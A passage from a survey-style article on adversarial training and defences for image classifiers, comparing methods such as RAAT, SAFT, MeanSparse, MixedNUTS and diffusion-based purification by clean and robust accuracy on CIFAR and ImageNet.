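| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32% / 17.07% | 46.77% / 17.88% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 28-layer wide ResNet | 47.79% / 20.00% | 49.32% / 21.30% |

Both accuracies rise in five of the six rows, without extra data. But the gains are small, and the new ideas may not account for all of them. Cons-AT, an earlier method that trains the network to agree on two attacked copies of an image, scored 83.42% on clean images and 47.72% under attack with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Its difference from RAAT there is within the variation between runs. RAAT's lead was clearer with the wide ResNet, at 0.6 points on clean images and 0.9 under attack. A second version, RAAT++, scored about the same as TRADES on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, reaching 79.70% and 47.50% compared with 79.67% and 47.62%.

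RAAT also helps when added to a stronger method. ReBAT, a 2023 method that averages the network's weights over the course of training, scored 82.09% and 50.72% on CIFAR-10 with a similar 18-layer network, and adding RAAT raised these scores to 82.76% and 51.65%. These comparisons use equal data but probably not equal computation, because RAAT attacks two copies of every image where PGD training attacks one.

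### Changing fewer weights

An ordinarily trained network is already accurate, so adversarial training might reduce its clean accuracy less if it left most of the weights unchanged. Sparse adversarial fine-tuning (SAFT) tests this idea. Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one that developed RAAT, adversarially trained ViT-B, a transformer with 85 million weights, on CIFAR-10. They found that 5% of the weights received 67.7% of the total gradient. SAFT finds those weights in one pass through the data, then trains only them.

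| Training, ViT-B on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.26% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, all weights | 85.04% | 41.16% |
| SAFT, 1% of weights selected | 81.51% | 40.82% |
| SAFT, 5% selected | 82.55% | 41.61% |
| SAFT, 7% selected | 82.66% | 41.68% |

Freezing weights did not protect clean accuracy, which was lowest when SAFT trained the fewest weights and highest when all the weights were trained. On two other transformers, SAFT had lower accuracy than full adversarial training on both clean and adversarial images. With the TRADES loss, SAFT had 87.00% clean accuracy compared with 86.24% for full training, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.3 points lower.

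SAFT beats LoRA, the usual way of fine-tuning a large network with limited computing resources, which reached 79.51% and 38.63% in the same setting. SAFT also used 15% less memory than full training but no less time. This helps someone with a small GPU, but it is not evidence that the loss of clean accuracy can be avoided.

### Suppressing small variations inside the network

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) modifies an adversarially trained network without further training, and it produced the most robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers in Bunzel's survey. The method runs the training images through the network once to compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel, a set of internal features that share one filter. It then inserts a step before every activation function to replace any value within α·σ of the mean with the mean itself, leaving other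 values unchanged.

If a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and α is 0.25, every value from 0.4 to 0.6 becomes 0.5. An attacker who moves a feature from 0.52 to 0.58 therefore doesn't change the output. The rationale is that values near the mean are common and carry little information about the class, but an attacker can still combine many small changes to them. The method is weak at the edge of the band, where moving a feature from 0.58 to 0.62 changes the output from 0.5 to 0.62, three times as much as the input.

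| Network and budget | Clean, before and after | AutoAttack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 94-layer wide ResNet, 8/255 | 93.68%, 93.63% | 73.71%, 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 70-layer wide ResNet, 8/255 | 75.22%, 75.17% | 42.67%, 44.78% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L, 4/255 | 78.92%, 78.86% | 59.56%, 62.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 70-layer wide ResNet, l2 budget of 0.5 | 95.54%, 95.49% | 84.97%, 87.28% |

Robust accuracy rises by 1.6 to 2.6 points, and clean accuracy barely changes. The method adds very little computation, since the pass through CIFAR-10 took under two minutes for the networks that Amini and colleagues timed. If the gain is real, it is the clearest case of more robustness from the same data and almost the same computation. With a wider band, this method also trades clean accuracy for robustness. With ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet, an α of 0.5 raised accuracy under the cross-entropy version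 of PGD from 60.28% to 62.32% but lowered clean accuracy from 78.02% to 76.90%.

Amini and colleagues acknowledge the concern that MeanSparse masks gradients, since its output is constant inside the band and the gradient there is zero. They offer three kinds of evidence that masking doesn't account for all of the gain. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, MeanSparse improved the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 by about three points. Adding MeanSparse to an ordinarily trained network left its accuracy at 8/255 near zero, so the masking is too weak to stop an attack by itself. They also designed an adaptive attack that steers the perturbation away from features the band would block. Under 50-step PGD, the same ResNet scored 51.56% without MeanSparse and 53.89% with it at α = 0.20, and the adaptive attack lowered the second figure only to 53.56%.

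This adaptive attack doesn't restore the missing gradients, so it may fail to find perturbations that push a feature out of the band. BPDA could restore them by treating the step as if it left its input unchanged. Nobody outside the team appears to have published an adaptive attack on the record-holding networks, and a better attack could erase a gain of only two points.

### Mixing an accurate classifier with a robust one

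A defender can combine an accurate network with a robust one instead of training one network to be both. Under attack, the accurate network is often confident and wrong, so the defender needs a way to decide which network to trust. In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) rely on the robust network's confidence, which they measure by the margin, the difference between the probabilities of its top two classes. In the robust networks they examined, the margin was typically larger for correct answers than for wrong ones, even when the correct answers were for attacked images and the wrong ones for clean images.

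MixedNUTS gives the accurate network's chosen class a vote of 1 − α and adds the robust network's probabilities multiplied by α. The robust network therefore gets its way whenever its margin is greater than

(1 − α) / α

With α = 0.6, the threshold is 0.67. In one example, the robust network gives "cat" 0.85 and "dog" 0.10, while the accurate network predicts "dog". Cat scores 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51 and dog scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.46, so cat wins. If the robust network were less confident, with 0.50 for cat and 0.40 for dog, dog would win by 0.64 to 0.30.

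Before mixing, MixedNUTS widens the gap between confident and unconfident answers. It rescales the robust network's scores, pushes the low ones toward zero and raises the rest to a power (4 on CIFAR-10). It searches 512 combinations of settings for the one that lets the accurate network correct the most errors on clean images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the chosen settings must also keep 98.5% of the robust network's correct answers under attack above the threshold.

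| Dataset and budget | Robust network | Accurate network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.27% / 71.07% | 98.50% / 0% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22% / 42.67% | 91.38% / 0% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.92% / 59.56% | 86.18% / 0% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

The first figure in each pair is clean accuracy and the second is accuracy under AutoAttack, which Bai and colleagues adapted to the mixture. On CIFAR-100, the mixture gains almost eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy, a far better trade-off than adjusting β gives.

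An attacker who knows about the mixture can't directly use the accurate network's gradient, which is zero because the mixture takes only that network's top class. Bai and colleagues got around this by computing gradients on a smooth version of the mixture and applying the resulting perturbations to the real one. On CIFAR-100 this lowered accuracy to 41.80%, and Square Attack then found no further errors. An attack that went through the robust network's transformation in full left accuracy at 42.97%, and Square Attack then found 12 more vulnerable images. A second way of restoring the gradients gave 41.91%. The mixture's structure is another reason to trust these scores, because the accurate network's vote never exceeds 1 − α, however badly it is fooled, so the attacker still has to shrink the robust network's margin.

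The mixture works because an image that the robust network gets wrong when clean already counts as an error under attack. Letting a fragile network answer that image correctly raises clean accuracy without reducing robustness on any image that was safe before. This would fail in the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, where an attacked example looks exactly like a clean one from the other class and the strong feature is no more decisive when it is right than when it is wrong. Confidence is evidently more informative in photographs, so some of that problem's conflict between accuracy and robustness doesn't apply to them.

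MixedNUTS runs both networks on every image, which increases computation by 25% on CIFAR-10 and doubles it on ImageNet, and its accurate networks were trained on large additional datasets. Extra data can't fully explain its results, however. Bai and colleagues also mixed two CIFAR-10 networks trained with β = 0 and β = 6, and on 1,000 test images the mixture offered better combinations of accuracy and robustness than TRADES networks trained with β = 0.1 and β = 0.3. A single TRADES network as large as the mixture did no better than the smaller ones, though Bai and colleagues suspect its training schedule didn't suit its size.

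### Purifying with less damage

A purifier can preserve more of the image by steering the result toward the input, adding less noise, or adding no fresh noise while denoising. Li and colleagues tested all three on CIFAR-10 against 200-step PGD at 8/255, a demanding attack that averages 20 runs of the purifier at each step.

With a 70-layer wide ResNet as the classifier, adding guidance (steering) to DiffPure raised clean accuracy only slightly, from about 92.5% to 93.16%, and cut robust accuracy almost in half, from 42.2% to 22.07%. This drop supports the objection by Nguyen and colleagues that guidance toward an attacked image can rebuild the perturbation.

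Reducing the noise is a more even exchange. These results are for DiffPure with five denoising steps and no fresh noise:

| Diffusion length | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 92.38% | 42.16% |
| 0.11 | 91.21% | 43.75% |
| 0.12 | 91.01% | 44.53% |
| 0.13 | 89.84% | 47.85% |
| 0.14 | 89.45% | 48.43% |
| 0.15 | 87.89% | 49.02% |

Shortening the process from 0.15 to 0.10 recovers 4.5 points of clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy by 6.9 points. Leaving out the fresh noise has a similar effect. With 100 denoising steps at a length of 0.10, this change raised clean accuracy from 90.49% to 93.50% and lowered robust accuracy from 45.83% to 41.21%.

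Fine-tuning the classifier on purified images can reduce the loss in clean accuracy, but it can't restore detail that the purifier has destroyed. Guo and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on smoothed images, and it was still about ten percentage points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary ResNet-50.

Li and colleagues instead kept the classifier fixed and fine-tuned the diffusion model. Their method, ADBM, attacks a training image, adds noise, and teaches the model to recover the clean image rather than the attacked one. Fine-tuning took about a tenth as many steps as training the original diffusion model. Robust accuracy rose from 42.2% to 47.7%, while clean accuracy went from 92.5% to 91.9%, a difference within the measurement error. DiffPure matches that robustness at a length of 0.13, but its clean accuracy is then about two points lower than ADBM's. ADBM also improved robustness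 to l1 and l2 attacks, which were not used in its training. PuriFlow, the combination of super-resolution and diffusion, also had higher clean and robust accuracy than DiffPure on ImageNet under AutoAttack.

### How much of the gap remains

The next table shows how many percentage points each classifier's clean accuracy falls below that of an undefended one. The undefended classifier has the same architecture, except in the MixedNUTS rows, where it is the accurate classifier in the mixture.

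| Change | Dataset | Gap before | Gap after | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better synthetic images | CIFAR-10 | 8.3 | 3.8 | A better image generator |
| RAAT, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 10.1 | 9.3 | A second attacked copy of each image |
| SAFT, ViT-B | CIFAR-10 | 11.2 | 13.7 | Nothing extra |
| ADBM | CIFAR-10 | 4.5 | 5.1 | A fine-tuned diffusion model |
| MixedNUTS | CIFAR-10 | 5.2 | 3.3 | A second network and its training data |
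| MixedNUTS | CIFAR-100 | 16.2 | 8.3 | The same |
| MixedNUTS | ImageNet | 7.3 | 4.7 | The same |

The undefended accuracy is 93.02% for ResNet-18, as listed by Bunzel, and 97.02% for the synthetic images, as measured by Li and colleagues. Using the 95.79% that Park and colleagues report for the same design instead would make the remaining gap for the synthetic images 2.5 points. The table omits MeanSparse because it raises robustness without changing the gap in clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 record holder is still 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's survey.

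All the methods that greatly reduced the loss used better data or a second network. With only the original training images, RAAT closed less than a tenth of the gap on CIFAR-10.
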